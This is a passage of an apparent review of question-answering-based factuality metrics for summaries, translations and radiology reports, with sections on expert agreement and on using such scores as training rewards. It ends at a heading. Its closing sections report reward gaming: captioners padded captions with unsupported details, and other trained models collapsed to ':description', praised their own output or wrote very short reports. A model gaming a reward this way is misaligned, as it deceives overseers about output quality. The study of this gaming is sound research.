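Kamoi and colleagues used two existing datasets in which people had marked the wrong words in machine-written summaries. The test sets contained 196 summaries from XSum and 150 from CNN/DailyMail. The researchers used QAFactEval and the candidate-derived half of QuestEval to label each name and noun phrase as right or wrong, and compared them with a trivial baseline that flagged any content word missing from the article. The baseline located errors better than both metrics on every test set, even on one where both metrics were better at judging whole summaries. The setup favored the metrics because it ignored the roughly one in four wrong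 words outside names and noun phrases.

The table gives results from CLIFF, the larger of the two datasets. The last two columns show how often each metric accepted a correct phrase.

| Metric and summaries | Questions from faulty summaries with an inherited error | Correct phrases accepted, clean question | Correct phrases accepted, question with invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval, CNN/DailyMail | 26% | 98.7% | 93.9% |
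| QuestEval, XSum | 48% | 56.0% | 30.5% |
| QAFactEval, CNN/DailyMail | 45% | 92.8% | 65.4% |
| QAFactEval, XSum | 99% | 65.4% | 63.8% |

QAFactEval inherits more errors because its questions are longer. On CNN/DailyMail, these errors make localisation much worse. On XSum, however, invented content in the question makes hardly any difference, and QAFactEval rejects about a third of correct phrases even when the question contains none. Inherited errors therefore contribute to poor localisation, but they can't be the main cause in every case.

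Shorter questions repeat less of the summary but can be too vague. Another summary correctly said there was heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. When asked "Where was there heavy rain?", a reader of the article could reasonably answer "Norfolk and Lincolnshire", which were also affected, and the metric would then flag "Cambridgeshire" as wrong.

To find out whether better questions would help, Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions for 150 summaries, with short, medium and long versions for each phrase. Questions of any one length located errors no better than QAFactEval's automatic questions. Choosing the best version for each phrase helped, but only someone who already knew which phrases were wrong could make that choice. Picking the best of several noisy results would improve the score somewhat even if question length didn't matter.

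Kamoi and colleagues conclude that stronger models won't fix the problem and that developers should prefer entailment methods, which directly test whether the source supports a statement. Their evidence is strong against using question answering to pinpoint errors, but not against using it to judge whether a whole text contains any, because an error can affect other questions only if the text already contains one. The problem does affect how far the score falls, since a single invented phrase can make every question about a sentence fail, and the sentence then scores no better than one that is entirely made up.

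In newer work, Raha and colleagues compared the Cross-Examination Framework's failed questions with errors that people had marked in news summaries. Of the 38 errors involving information from outside the article, 33 had a matching failed question, as did about two thirds of errors of all kinds. These results look more encouraging, but they don't show how many failed questions point to correct words, which is what Kamoi and colleagues measured.

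In the nodule example, the objection applies if the generator produces "Where is the 10 mm nodule with a smooth margin?" from the candidate. The reference describes no such nodule, so a strict reader returns a null, and the metric flags "right upper lobe" even though that location is correct. The question "Where is the nodule?" avoids the problem as long as the reference describes only one nodule.

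Questions written from the reference can't repeat the candidate's errors, because the reference is taken as correct. But extra details can still make them fail, as with CT-FineBench's question about the consolidation in the right lung. Similarly, "Where is the 12 mm nodule with an irregular margin?" would count the candidate's correct location as an omission. Anyone using the failed questions to correct the report would again look for the error in the wrong phrase.

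Questions that name only a finding and one attribute, as most of CT-FineBench's do, largely avoid this problem in both directions. "How severe is the cardiomegaly?" does repeat the invented finding, but flagging the answer "mild" is fair because the reference supports neither the finding nor its severity. A developer could therefore use the same schema to generate questions from the candidate, then answer them from the reference. If the schema includes heart size, this would catch the enlarged heart and flag the right words.

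## How well do the scores agree with expert judgement?

Developers test a metric by comparing its scores with the judgements of people who have read the same texts. If people rated the texts on a scale, developers usually calculate the correlation between the ratings and the scores. If people only labelled each text consistent or inconsistent, developers check whether the metric sorts the texts the same way. Another test needs hardly any human ratings. The tester alters a text and checks whether the score falls when the facts change and stays the same when only the wording changes.

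### Correlation, classification and altered texts

Suppose several systems each generate a text from the same $N$ inputs. Let $X_{ij}$ be the metric's score for the text that system $j$ generated from input $i$, and $Z_{ij}$ the human score for that text. The two standard correlations are

$$r_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\operatorname{Corr}_j\bigl(X_{ij},Z_{ij}\bigr), \qquad r_{\text{system}} = \operatorname{Corr}_j\Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i X_{ij},\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_i Z_{ij}\Bigr)$$

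A text-level correlation is calculated among texts made from the same input, then averaged over the inputs. A system-level correlation is calculated from each system's average scores. "Corr" can be Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, or Spearman's, which does the same with ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.76 means 88% of pairs are in the same order.

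*TRUE* argues that users cannot learn from a system-level correlation how often a metric will be right about a single text. It therefore measures how well metrics classify individual texts, using the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Expressed as a percentage, it is 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect metric. Unlike balanced accuracy, it does not depend on a threshold.

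*GO FIGURE* (2020) lists five conditions that a factuality metric should meet on altered texts. One is sensitivity, which means that the score should reflect how much error a summary has, not just whether it has any. ROUGE often fails this condition. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) notes that ROUGE sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more planted errors.

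### The summarisation metrics

*Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* tested QAEval on summaries from 58 summarisers in TAC 2008. Expert judges had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it met a stated information need. The paper also used SummEval, which has 16 summarisers and ratings of relevance. The system columns below give Kendall's τ, and the summary columns give Pearson's correlation.

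| Metric | TAC 2008: systems | TAC 2008: summaries | SummEval: systems | SummEval: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAEval, exact match | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| QAEval, F1 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| APES | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Pyramid Method (by hand) | 0.70 | 0.59 | – | – |

QAEval ranked systems better than ROUGE did, and even slightly better than the Pyramid Method. But it was no better than ROUGE at ranking single summaries, where each score depends on far fewer questions.

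A correlation with human ratings doesn't show what a metric measures. In *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2021) correlated metrics with the Pyramid Method, a human comparison, and with ROUGE-1. QAEval's F1 version correlated about equally with both, at 0.57 with the Pyramid Method and 0.59 with ROUGE-1. METEOR, a word-matching metric, correlated at 0.63 with the Pyramid Method but 0.91 with ROUGE-1, and most of the other metrics showed a similar gap. Deutsch and Roth conclude that QAEval captures shared information better than metrics that mainly detect shared topics. The argument is indirect, because QAEval agrees with the Pyramid Method no more closely than ROUGE-1 does (0.59), though it makes different mistakes.

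Entailment metrics, which test directly whether the article implies each sentence of the summary, were harder for QAFactEval to outperform. Fabbri and colleagues compared both kinds of metric by balanced accuracy on the test portion of SummaC.

| Dataset | QAFactEval | Best entailment metric (MNLI) | QuestEval | QAFactEval with entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGS | 75.1 | 67.6 | 59.4 | 78.1 |
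| XSF | 63.1 | 61.5 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Polytope | 79.8 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 83.7 |
| FactCC | 84.1 | 89.8 | 66.5 | 89.3 |
| SummEval | 80.9 | 78.7 | 68.4 | 80.5 |
| FRANK | 83.9 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 84.3 |
| Average | 77.8 | 75.7 | 68.2 | 79.5 |

The lead is large over QuestEval but only two points over entailment. Fabbri and colleagues mark only the combined metric's average as a statistically significant improvement on earlier work. That metric feeds the question-answering and entailment scores into a small network trained on a little human-labelled data. Training either method alone on the same data did not help, so the gain seems to come from combining them.

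QAFactEval's text-level correlations with human ratings also depended heavily on the kind of summary. They ranged from 0.61 to 0.68 on three sets of CNN/DailyMail summaries, which copy from their articles, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 on three sets of XSum summaries, which rephrase far more.

*TRUE* extended the comparison to dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking. It rebuilt Q² with models of 11 billion parameters and used a model of the same size for one of the entailment metrics. Over nine datasets, Q² had an average AUC of 80.7, and the two best entailment metrics had 81.5 and 81.4. QuestEval had 71.4, the same as BERTScore. Q² was therefore much closer to the best entailment metrics than to QuestEval, the other question-based metric. Model size is probably part of the reason, since a smaller version of one entailment metric scored 4.7 points lower.

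Averaging the scores of Q² and the two entailment metrics raised the AUC to 86.0. Together with the SummaC result, this suggests that question answering and entailment models each detect some errors that the other misses, although averages of noisy scores tend to beat the individual scores anyway.

In *TRUE*, 35 of 80 texts that all three of these metrics misclassified seemed to have the wrong human label, compared with only 10 in a random sample of 100. This limits any such test, because the differences between good metrics come partly from the texts whose human labels are least reliable. But the metrics did get some texts wrong. One summary said that police had questioned the French politician François Fillon and his wife over claims that she "worked illegally", when the claims were that she had been paid for fake work. Q² gave the summary a high score because most questions about that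 sentence had the same answer in the summary and its source.

### Language-model judges and claim checkers

Since then, two alternatives have become common. A language-model judge receives both texts and a prompt and returns a score. A claim checker compares one statement at a time with the source, often using a small model trained for the purpose.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, ran one of the few outside comparisons that include a question-based metric. They tested QuestEval against an entailment metric, three specialised models including the claim checker MiniCheck, and GPT-4o-mini as a judge. They first trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. A text counted as easy if the classifier was confident and correct, and as hard if it was confident and wrong. Every metric did worse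 on the hard texts, but the performance of QuestEval and the entailment metric already fell sharply at medium difficulty, where MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini declined less.

They also used pairs of summaries, one faulty and the other corrected by a person with as few changes as possible. The corrections did not meaningfully improve QuestEval's score. This failure is serious but understandable, because a minimal correction changes the answers to only a few questions, and the half of QuestEval that draws questions from the article gives credit for any answer, right or wrong. Adding a random sentence from the article to a faulty summary disproportionately raised the scores of most other metrics, in many cases by at least as much as a real correction did. QuestEval's score did not rise disproportionately.

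GPT-4o-mini did best overall, responding to corrections and largely ignoring harmless edits. But when Ramprasad and Wallace gave it source texts with false information, it scored an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the corresponding mistake when the sources were true. Question-based metrics can have the same problem, both in reading the answers and in comparing them.

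QuestEval dates from 2021 and uses small models, so its poor results are weak evidence of how a question-based metric would perform with a current language model. Gharsallah and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They took correct answers to general-knowledge questions and had a language model corrupt them in four steps. In an answer about American independence, the first step moves the declaration from July 4 to August 5, and by the last step the colonies win independence from Spain. A good metric should rank all five versions in order. A pipeline that splits both texts into claims and checks them against each other tracked the decline better than language-model judges did. A question-based metric breaks up a text in much the same way, so it might share this advantage, but the experiment did not include one, and its judges date from 2025.

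Having the same strong model score the same texts twice, once through questions and once directly, would show whether the questions improve agreement with experts. Neither CT-FineBench nor ReportQA includes this comparison. The main language-model metric they compare against is GREEN, a 2024 metric whose model learned from GPT-4 to list clinical errors in radiology reports. If CT-FineBench, which runs on Qwen3-Max, agrees with experts more closely than GREEN does, the reason may be the questions, or it may be that Qwen3-Max is a better model than the one GREEN uses.

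### Radiologists' ratings

Yuan and colleagues sampled 100 generated chest reports and 100 generated abdominal reports, each set from a single generator. Two experts independently rated each report's factual accuracy on a ten-point scale by comparing it with the reference, and the human score was the average of their ratings. In the table below, RadGraph compares the findings and anatomical terms it extracts from the generated report and the reference. RaTEScore compares medical terms by meaning.

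| Metric | Chest: Pearson | Chest: Spearman | Abdomen: Pearson | Abdomen: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-FineBench | 0.622 | 0.490 | 0.326 | 0.401 |
| RaTEScore | 0.521 | 0.434 | 0.334 | 0.303 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.495 | 0.479 | 0.168 | 0.114 |
| BERTScore | 0.349 | 0.342 | 0.311 | 0.293 |
| RadGraph | 0.163 | 0.171 | 0.369 | 0.341 |
| GREEN | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.309 | 0.228 |

CT-FineBench comes first in three of the four columns, but the table doesn't establish that it agrees best with experts. With 100 reports, the usual 95% interval is 0.48 to 0.73 for its correlation of 0.622, and 0.36 to 0.65 for RaTEScore's 0.521. Since both metrics scored the same reports, the proper test is of the difference between the correlations. If the two metrics correlate with each other at about 0.5, that difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.08, so chance could easily account for it.

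More surprisingly, BLEU-2, which counts shared words and word pairs, ranks chest reports almost as well as a procedure that uses fifteen questions per report. On abdominal reports, BLEU-2 drops almost to the bottom, while RadGraph rises from near the bottom to first by Pearson correlation. Because the metrics' rankings change so much between the two sets of reports, the sample and the report generator probably matter as much as the metric.

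CT-FineBench's own fall from 0.622 to 0.326 may be due to the small number of questions. An abdominal report has four on average, so a single misreading can move its score by 25 points. The experts could also lower their rating for invented findings, which CT-FineBench ignores.

Yuan and colleagues also found that CT-FineBench correlates only moderately with the other metrics, which they take as a sign that it captures something the others miss. They may be right, but noise would also lower those correlations.

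Shi and colleagues tested ReportQA on RadEvalX, a public set of 100 pairs of chest X-ray reports in which two radiologists had marked the errors. QAScore's correlation with the total number of errors was 0.451 by Pearson and 0.391 by Kendall, ignoring the minus sign (higher scores go with fewer errors). GREEN had 0.419 and 0.315, and CheXbert, which only checks whether selected findings are present, had 0.387 and 0.290. The 95% interval for QAScore's Pearson correlation is about 0.28 to 0.59, which includes the Pearson correlations of the other two metrics. The test did not include any of ReportQA's CT reports.

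### Longer reports have more errors

The radiology tests also have a weakness that the TAC data avoids. TAC compares summaries of the same articles, whereas CT-FineBench's sample and RadEvalX pool reports on different patients. Complicated scans tend to need longer reports, which have more room for errors, so a metric that merely gives complicated cases lower scores can appear to agree with the radiologists.

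Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *RadRef*, using ReXVal, a set of 50 chest X-rays with four candidate reports each, marked by six radiologists. Across patients, the number of errors correlated with report length (Kendall's τ = 0.546). This is higher than QAScore's 0.391 on RadEvalX, although the datasets differ. Nobody seems to have checked how much of QAScore's or CT-FineBench's correlation would remain after correcting for length.

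Schwartz and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only reports on the same X-ray. Leaving out ties, they count how often a metric scores the report with fewer errors as better. GREEN was right in 73.9% of pairs, CRIMSON in 76.9%, and BLEU-4 in 45.1%, which is no better than chance. They mention ICARE and ReportQA as related work but don't include either in their main comparison. The candidates in ReXVal are real reports on other patients, so their errors may differ from those of current report generators.

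Radiologists don't agree perfectly with each other either. In a separate part of the study, two radiologists marked a generated and a human report on each of 100 X-rays. Their rankings of the reports by how much was omitted agreed at a τ of only 0.386, so a metric shouldn't be expected to get close to 1 on such a task. Yuan and colleagues don't report how well their two experts agreed, so it's hard to say whether 0.622 is close to the best a metric could do or far below it.

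The choice of reports can also reverse a result. GREEN was almost useless on Yuan and colleagues' chest reports, with a Spearman correlation of 0.088. In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) tested GREEN and seven other metrics on reports for scans from the same collection, CT-RATE, and GREEN came first, with a correlation of 0.70. They used seven report generators and selected the 25 reports from each on which the metrics disagreed most, 175 in all. This makes the sample unusual, and its scores are probably more spread out than those in a random sample. Still, GREEN's results vary so much between samples that comparing CT-FineBench with it is a poor way to judge CT-FineBench. Sharma and colleagues did not test any question-based metric, and no outside group seems to have tested CT-FineBench or ReportQA against radiologists yet.

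### Planted errors in CT reports

Yuan and colleagues' second test uses the paraphrased and altered reports instead of ratings. These are the reports for which BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore all scored the wrong version higher. The full comparison includes the clinical metrics and abdominal reports.

| Metric | Chest: paraphrased | Chest: altered | Abdomen: paraphrased | Abdomen: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
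| BLEU-2 | 28.0 | 70.0 | 29.8 | 60.5 |
| RadGraph | 22.2 | 42.9 | 53.3 | 63.4 |
| RaTEScore | 77.3 | 76.2 | 81.2 | 80.0 |
| GREEN | 56.1 | 19.2 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| CT-FineBench | 74.5 | 39.1 | 86.9 | 45.6 |

CT-FineBench clearly separates the two kinds of report, while RadGraph and RaTEScore do not. Yuan and colleagues call it the only metric that behaves as desired, but GREEN also scores the paraphrases higher on both kinds of scan. On chest reports, GREEN's gap is slightly wider than CT-FineBench's, at 36.9 points against 35.4. On abdominal reports, however, GREEN gives correct paraphrases an average of only 17.6, lower than the 30.2 it gives the flawed reports of an actual generator.

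The test suits CT-FineBench particularly well because the planted errors are in attributes such as location and size, which its questions cover. Yuan and colleagues also deliberately left out errors in which a finding changes from present to absent, and the test doesn't include invented findings that the questions wouldn't cover. It therefore shows that the questions detect the errors they were written to detect. A pipeline with a weak reader could fail even this test, so the result is useful, but it doesn't show how many real errors the metric would catch.

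The loss on correct paraphrases matters more when scoring a single report. A chest report has about 15 questions, so one wrong answer lowers the score by roughly 6.5 points. If the reference would score close to 100, rewording alone lowers the score as much as four wrong answers. A report that copies the radiologist's phrasing but gets one or two details wrong could then outscore a correct report that is worded differently. By the same arithmetic, the altered chest reports lost the equivalent of about nine answers, so the average altered report had far more than one error. Abdominal reports lose less from rewording, about half a question's worth.

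Other metrics have similar trouble with paraphrases. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model reword generated CT reports, RadGraph's scores changed by −42% to +69%, depending on the generator, while GREEN's changed much less. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) made seven kinds of harmless edit to summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers. Each of the six metrics tested gave different scores after some of the edits, and several did badly on sentences rewritten with an equivalent negation. None of the six generates questions, so the study can't show whether CT-FineBench's loss is unusually large.

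A fairer version of CT-FineBench's test would plant one error, then two, then several, as Sharma and colleagues did. On a scale from 0 to 1, GREEN scores fell by 0.08 after one error, by 0.13 after two and by 0.61 after several, while BERTScore never fell by more than about 0.02. A developer could run the same test on a question-based metric and also plant invented findings and reversed negations.

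### Errors marked in translations and summaries

Raha and colleagues tested the Cross-Examination Framework against human judgement in a different way, using English-to-Japanese translations in which experts had marked 3,168 errors. They checked whether each error corresponded to a failed question. Of the 852 errors that changed the meaning, 668 (78.4%) did, compared with 540 (23.3%) of the other 2,316, which were mostly matters of grammar and style. The gap is encouraging, because a metric of factual content should detect only the errors that change the meaning.

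They did the same with news summaries from FRANK, a dataset in which people have sorted the errors by type.

| Type of error | Errors | With a matching failed question |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation between people or things | 38 | 92.1% |
| Information from outside the article | 38 | 86.8% |
| Wrong person or thing | 167 | 86.2% |
| Wrong time, place or other circumstance | 33 | 84.8% |
| Wrong link between statements | 17 | 41.2% |
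| Wrong or unclear pronoun or other reference | 85 | 34.1% |
| Grammar that obscures the meaning | 64 | 26.6% |

Counting seven errors of other types, the framework matched expert judgement in 295 of 449 cases, or 65.7%. It does well where one name or fact has replaced another, and much less well with *coreference* errors, in which a word such as "he" points to the wrong person or to nobody. This is probably because the question generator replaces the pronoun with its guess at the person meant, so the error disappears before the question is asked.

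The matching is open to doubt. DeepSeek-V3 matched failed questions to marked errors, and a "clear conceptual overlap" between the problems they pointed to was enough. In the translation test, it also classified errors by whether they changed the meaning. The framework uses the same model as its judge, so the model's weaknesses could affect both the metric and the test of the metric. The rate of 23.3% for harmless errors gives a rough idea of how easily a match can arise when there is little to detect, although some of those errors may have affected the meaning.

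The results also lack a false-alarm rate, so a useless metric that failed every question would do extremely well on this test.

As a further argument for the framework's reliability, Raha and colleagues report that translations' scores against the English source correlate with their scores against a human translation, at 0.845 for Coverage and 0.846 for Consistency. This is useful for anyone who has no human translation to compare with. But both sets of scores come from the same method and model, so their agreement can't show that either set is right. The correlation for Conformity was only 0.457, which Raha and colleagues attribute to contradictions being rare, since nearly all the scores are close to 100.

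The framework also depends on a model that works well in both languages. Averaged over five models, the disagreement rate was 19.2 for Tigrinya and 2.5 for Japanese, so Raha and colleagues translated the Tigrinya translations back into English before scoring them. Any mistake in the back-translation then counts against the original translation.

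## What happens when the score is used to rank and train systems?

Report generators still score low on question-based benchmarks. CT-CHAT, the best chest CT generator that Yuan and colleagues tested on CT-FineBench, scored 15.8 out of 100, while correct paraphrases of the reference reports scored 74.5. Developers have also started to train generators on such scores. This can improve the texts, but a generator may also learn to score higher without becoming more accurate.

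### Which generators score highest?

In June 2026, Shi and colleagues tested ten vision-language models (which take images as well as text) with ReportQA. The table gives the average QAScore, on a scale from 0 to 1, for seven of them.

| Model | Chest X-ray | Chest CT | Brain CT | Abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
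| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Hulu-Med-32B | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| RadFM | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CT-CHAT | – | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

GPT-5.4 scores highest in every category except abdominal scans, where Claude Opus 4.6 leads and even RadFM, the weakest model on X-rays, scores higher than GPT-5.4. CT-CHAT, which is specialized for chest CT, scored zero on brain scans.

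The commercial models saw only three evenly spaced slices of each CT scan, and a small nodule can easily lie between them. Increasing the number of slices from one to nine raised GPT-5.4's score only modestly, but nine slices are still a small part of most scans. More detailed instructions helped GPT-5.4 and Hulu-Med but made little difference to Qwen3.5-27B, so another prompt could change the models' ranking.

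CT-FineBench, which draws its chest reports from the same collection, ranks RadFM, Hulu-Med and CT-CHAT in the same order. That agreement is weak support for the question-based method, because BLEU and all the other metrics in the comparison by Yuan and colleagues also produce this ranking. The size of the gap varies by metric. CT-CHAT's BLEU-2 is 2.5 times Hulu-Med's, but its CT-FineBench score is only 1.3 times as high. CT-CHAT comes from the team that published the reports, so part of its BLEU lead may come from matching their house style. Style can't be the whole explanation, though, because CT-CHAT's ReportQA score is also about twice Hulu-Med's.

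Across models and datasets, the reports were most accurate about whether a finding was present. They were next most accurate about location, size and certainty, with large differences between models. For most models, accuracy was close to zero on margin, chronicity and enhancement (how much a tissue brightens after contrast dye is injected).

An accuracy near zero is lower than guessing would give on a multiple-choice test. The reader must usually have chosen "Insufficient information", or the report didn't mention the finding, in which case ReportQA marks every question about it wrong. The low figures probably reflect missing statements more than false ones. They don't show whether a model failed to see an irregular margin or saw it and left it out.

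### Normal by default

Shi and colleagues also had models answer the questions directly from the image, without writing a report first. When given no image, models treated most findings as absent when they wrote whole reports, but leaned mildly towards "present" when they answered direct questions.

The bias in whole reports probably comes from the models' training text. Complete radiology reports mostly describe normal findings, so a model with no evidence falls back on a normal template. Shi and colleagues consider direct questioning the more promising approach, because training on questions about absent findings might correct its bias.

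Some models scored surprisingly well without an image. GPT-4o-mini did better without one, both when writing reports and when answering questions. A generator can earn points by guessing common findings. If it mentions mild brain atrophy in every report, it will be right about many elderly patients. ReportQA's filter removes questions that the judge can answer without a report, but it doesn't prevent this guessing.

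QAScore compares two texts, so it can't detect whether the generator used the scan. A correct guess still makes the report correct, but a good score alone is poor evidence that a model can read images. Publishing each model's score with and without the image would show how much the image contributed.

Ordinary training on reports may mainly teach a model the report template. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on brain CT reports and compared its reports with the untrained model's direct answers. The fine-tuned model did better on broad categories such as brain atrophy, but about equally well on specific findings such as diffuse brain atrophy. Larger Qwen3.5 models did better when asked directly, but did not write consistently better reports. A report can therefore score low because the model chooses poorly what to include, as well as because it misreads the scan.

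### Turning the score into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. A question-based score can supply the reward automatically:

1. The generator writes several texts for the same input.
2. A reader answers a set of questions from each text.
3. Each text's reward is its share of correct answers.
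4. Training makes the texts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

A common method for the last step is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). If text $i$ in a group earns reward $R_i$, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{sd}(R)}$$

If four captions for one photograph lead to 2, 4, 4 and 6 correct answers out of eight, their rewards are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, and their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training favours the last caption over the first. This requires no example of a perfect caption, but the reward provides no signal about statements that don't affect an answer.

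### News summaries, 2019

In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) trained a news summariser this way two years before QuestEval. They made questions by blanking out names in the source article, as APES does with reference summaries, and used BERT as the reader. The reward combined the word overlap between the reader's answers and the right ones, the probability the reader gave to the right answer, and ROUGE-L. They fitted the weights to human ratings, and the reader's probability got the largest weight. Half of the training signal still came from imitating human summaries.

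Three English speakers then rated summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 10.

| Reward | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.6 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| All three, equal weights | 38.3 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| All three, fitted weights | 37.9 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted weights, plus practice on the test articles | 38.0 | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human-written summaries | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

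The summariser trained on ROUGE alone would rank first by ROUGE-L, yet its summaries often began sensibly and then became nonsensical. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because the paper specifies the half-and-half split with ordinary training only for the question-based rewards, so the ROUGE version may have had less training in writing normal sentences.

The question-based reward raised relevance with little loss of readability. Because it does not require human summaries, the system could also be trained on the test articles. That is legitimate for someone who wants good summaries of those articles, but the organiser of a ranking would have to forbid it. The raters did not judge factual accuracy, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether the summaries became more truthful.

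### Image captions, 2025

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, applied the idea to image captions. The image takes the place of the reference text. A large vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, looks at each image and writes five multiple-choice questions. A smaller vision model then tries them with and without the image, and only questions that it usually gets right with the image and wrong without it remain. The reader, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, handles only text, so it depends on the caption $c$. With $N$ sampled questions $q_k$ and right answers $a_k$, the reward is

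$$R(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{reader}(c,\text{shuffle}(q_k))=a_k\bigr]$$

Shuffling the options matters because the reader is biased toward some positions in the list. Across five benchmarks, training with one sampled question per caption gave an average of 47.3, and training with four gave 48.4. The number of different questions mattered less. One question per image raised the average from 40.6 to 48.0, and three raised it only to 48.5. Training on the guessable questions that the filter had rejected lowered the results by 1.1 points on average.

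Training raised the 3-billion-parameter captioner's average score from 39.9 to 48.3 on a wider set of 11 benchmarks, where a text-only model answers questions from the captions. The 72-billion-parameter model had the same average without this training. But this test closely resembles the reward, and the model that answers the questions is a fine-tuned version of the one used in training.

Xing and colleagues also used the captions to train other vision models and compared the results with those from two existing caption collections. With the same images in each comparison, the new captions raised the average score over 12 benchmarks from 56.7 to 58.7 against one collection and from 57.1 to 59.9 against the other. These gains are smaller than those in the test that resembles the reward, but they are stronger evidence that the captions improved.

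### Radiology reports, 2026

MedQPA-Gen, by Liang and colleagues, trains a radiology report generator on two kinds of question. *Shared questions* cover topics that recur across a dataset's reference reports, such as the airways, the lung fields and the heart. *Dynamic questions* cover the details of one case, and a model writes them from the image and its reference report. The scoring procedure compares only the answers from the generated and reference reports, although the paper's introduction describes checking answers against the image and medical knowledge.

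Liang and colleagues first trained the generator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on about 4,000 reports by ordinary fine-tuning, then on the shared questions, and finally on both kinds of question. They tried GRPO and DPO (direct preference optimisation), which uses the scores to label reports as preferred or rejected and trains the model to favour the preferred ones. Eight people with a background in medical imaging rated reports on 100 chest X-rays.

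| Training | MedQPA score | Human score (0 to 1) | Rated best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.42 | 10% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.683 | 0.46 | 21% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.695 | 0.52 | 35% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 0.703 | 0.51 | 34% |

The human ratings are the important result here because the evaluators didn't use the reward. These ratings improved by at most about a quarter of a point on the original five-point scale. With a larger generator, MedGemma-27B, DPO did not improve on fine-tuning (0.741 against 0.745), which Liang and colleagues attribute to the small dataset.

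The MedQPA score also rose without training, from 0.542 to 0.672, when the prompt included ten worked examples of how MedQPA had marked earlier reports. One ordinary example accounted for about half of that gain. The full gain is several times larger than the gain from GRPO. However, Liang and colleagues report no human ratings for the prompted reports, so it is unclear how much of the gain reflects greater accuracy rather than a better fit to the marking scheme.

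MedQPA's points (2 for a match, 1 for an omission, 0.5 for an addition and 0 for a contradiction) create an odd incentive. If two reports that are both silent on a question count as matching, and $m$ is the probability that the reference addresses it, then a statement that never conflicts with the reference pays only if

$$2m+0.5(1-m) > m+2(1-m), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad m>0.6$$

A generator would therefore score better by leaving out a finding, even one it detects with certainty, if radiologists mention that finding only half the time. This discourages padding, but it could also train the generator to copy radiologists' omissions.

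### Gaming that researchers have observed

The clearest case of gaming a question-based reward is in *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which extended CapRL to video. Captions kept getting longer during training unless the researchers limited their length. A longer caption covers more possible questions. Without the limit, more than 30% of captions hit the maximum length and broke off, and many contained redundant text.

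The model trained with the limit still wrote much longer captions than before, and they contained more statements that the reference captions didn't support. The table compares the trained model with its starting point, Qwen3-VL-4B, on three tests that don't use the reward's questions. Recall measures how much of the reference the caption covers, and precision measures how much of the caption the reference supports.

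| Test | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

The fall in precision is to be expected from a reward that tests coverage and ignores additions. Yang and colleagues attribute part of it to correct details that the references lack, which is plausible for dense captions, but they also acknowledge that the captions occasionally contain invented details. More detail doesn't always bring more errors, though. On a separate test of image captions, coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7, and factuality also rose, but only from 79.3 to 80.5.

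Other rewards can be gamed too. When Xing and colleagues used a general reward model to judge caption quality, captions shrank until the output was only ":description". With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, the captions became long and contained repeated praise of their own quality. The researchers conclude that such judges are fundamentally unreliable, but the judges they used were small. In the later video experiments, a judge-based reward raised the average from 41.2 to 44.7, more than half the gain from the question-based reward, which raised it to 47.5.

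*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training on RadGraph's score for matching findings. That score improved, but no other metric did, and the reports became very short.

### Gaming that is only expected

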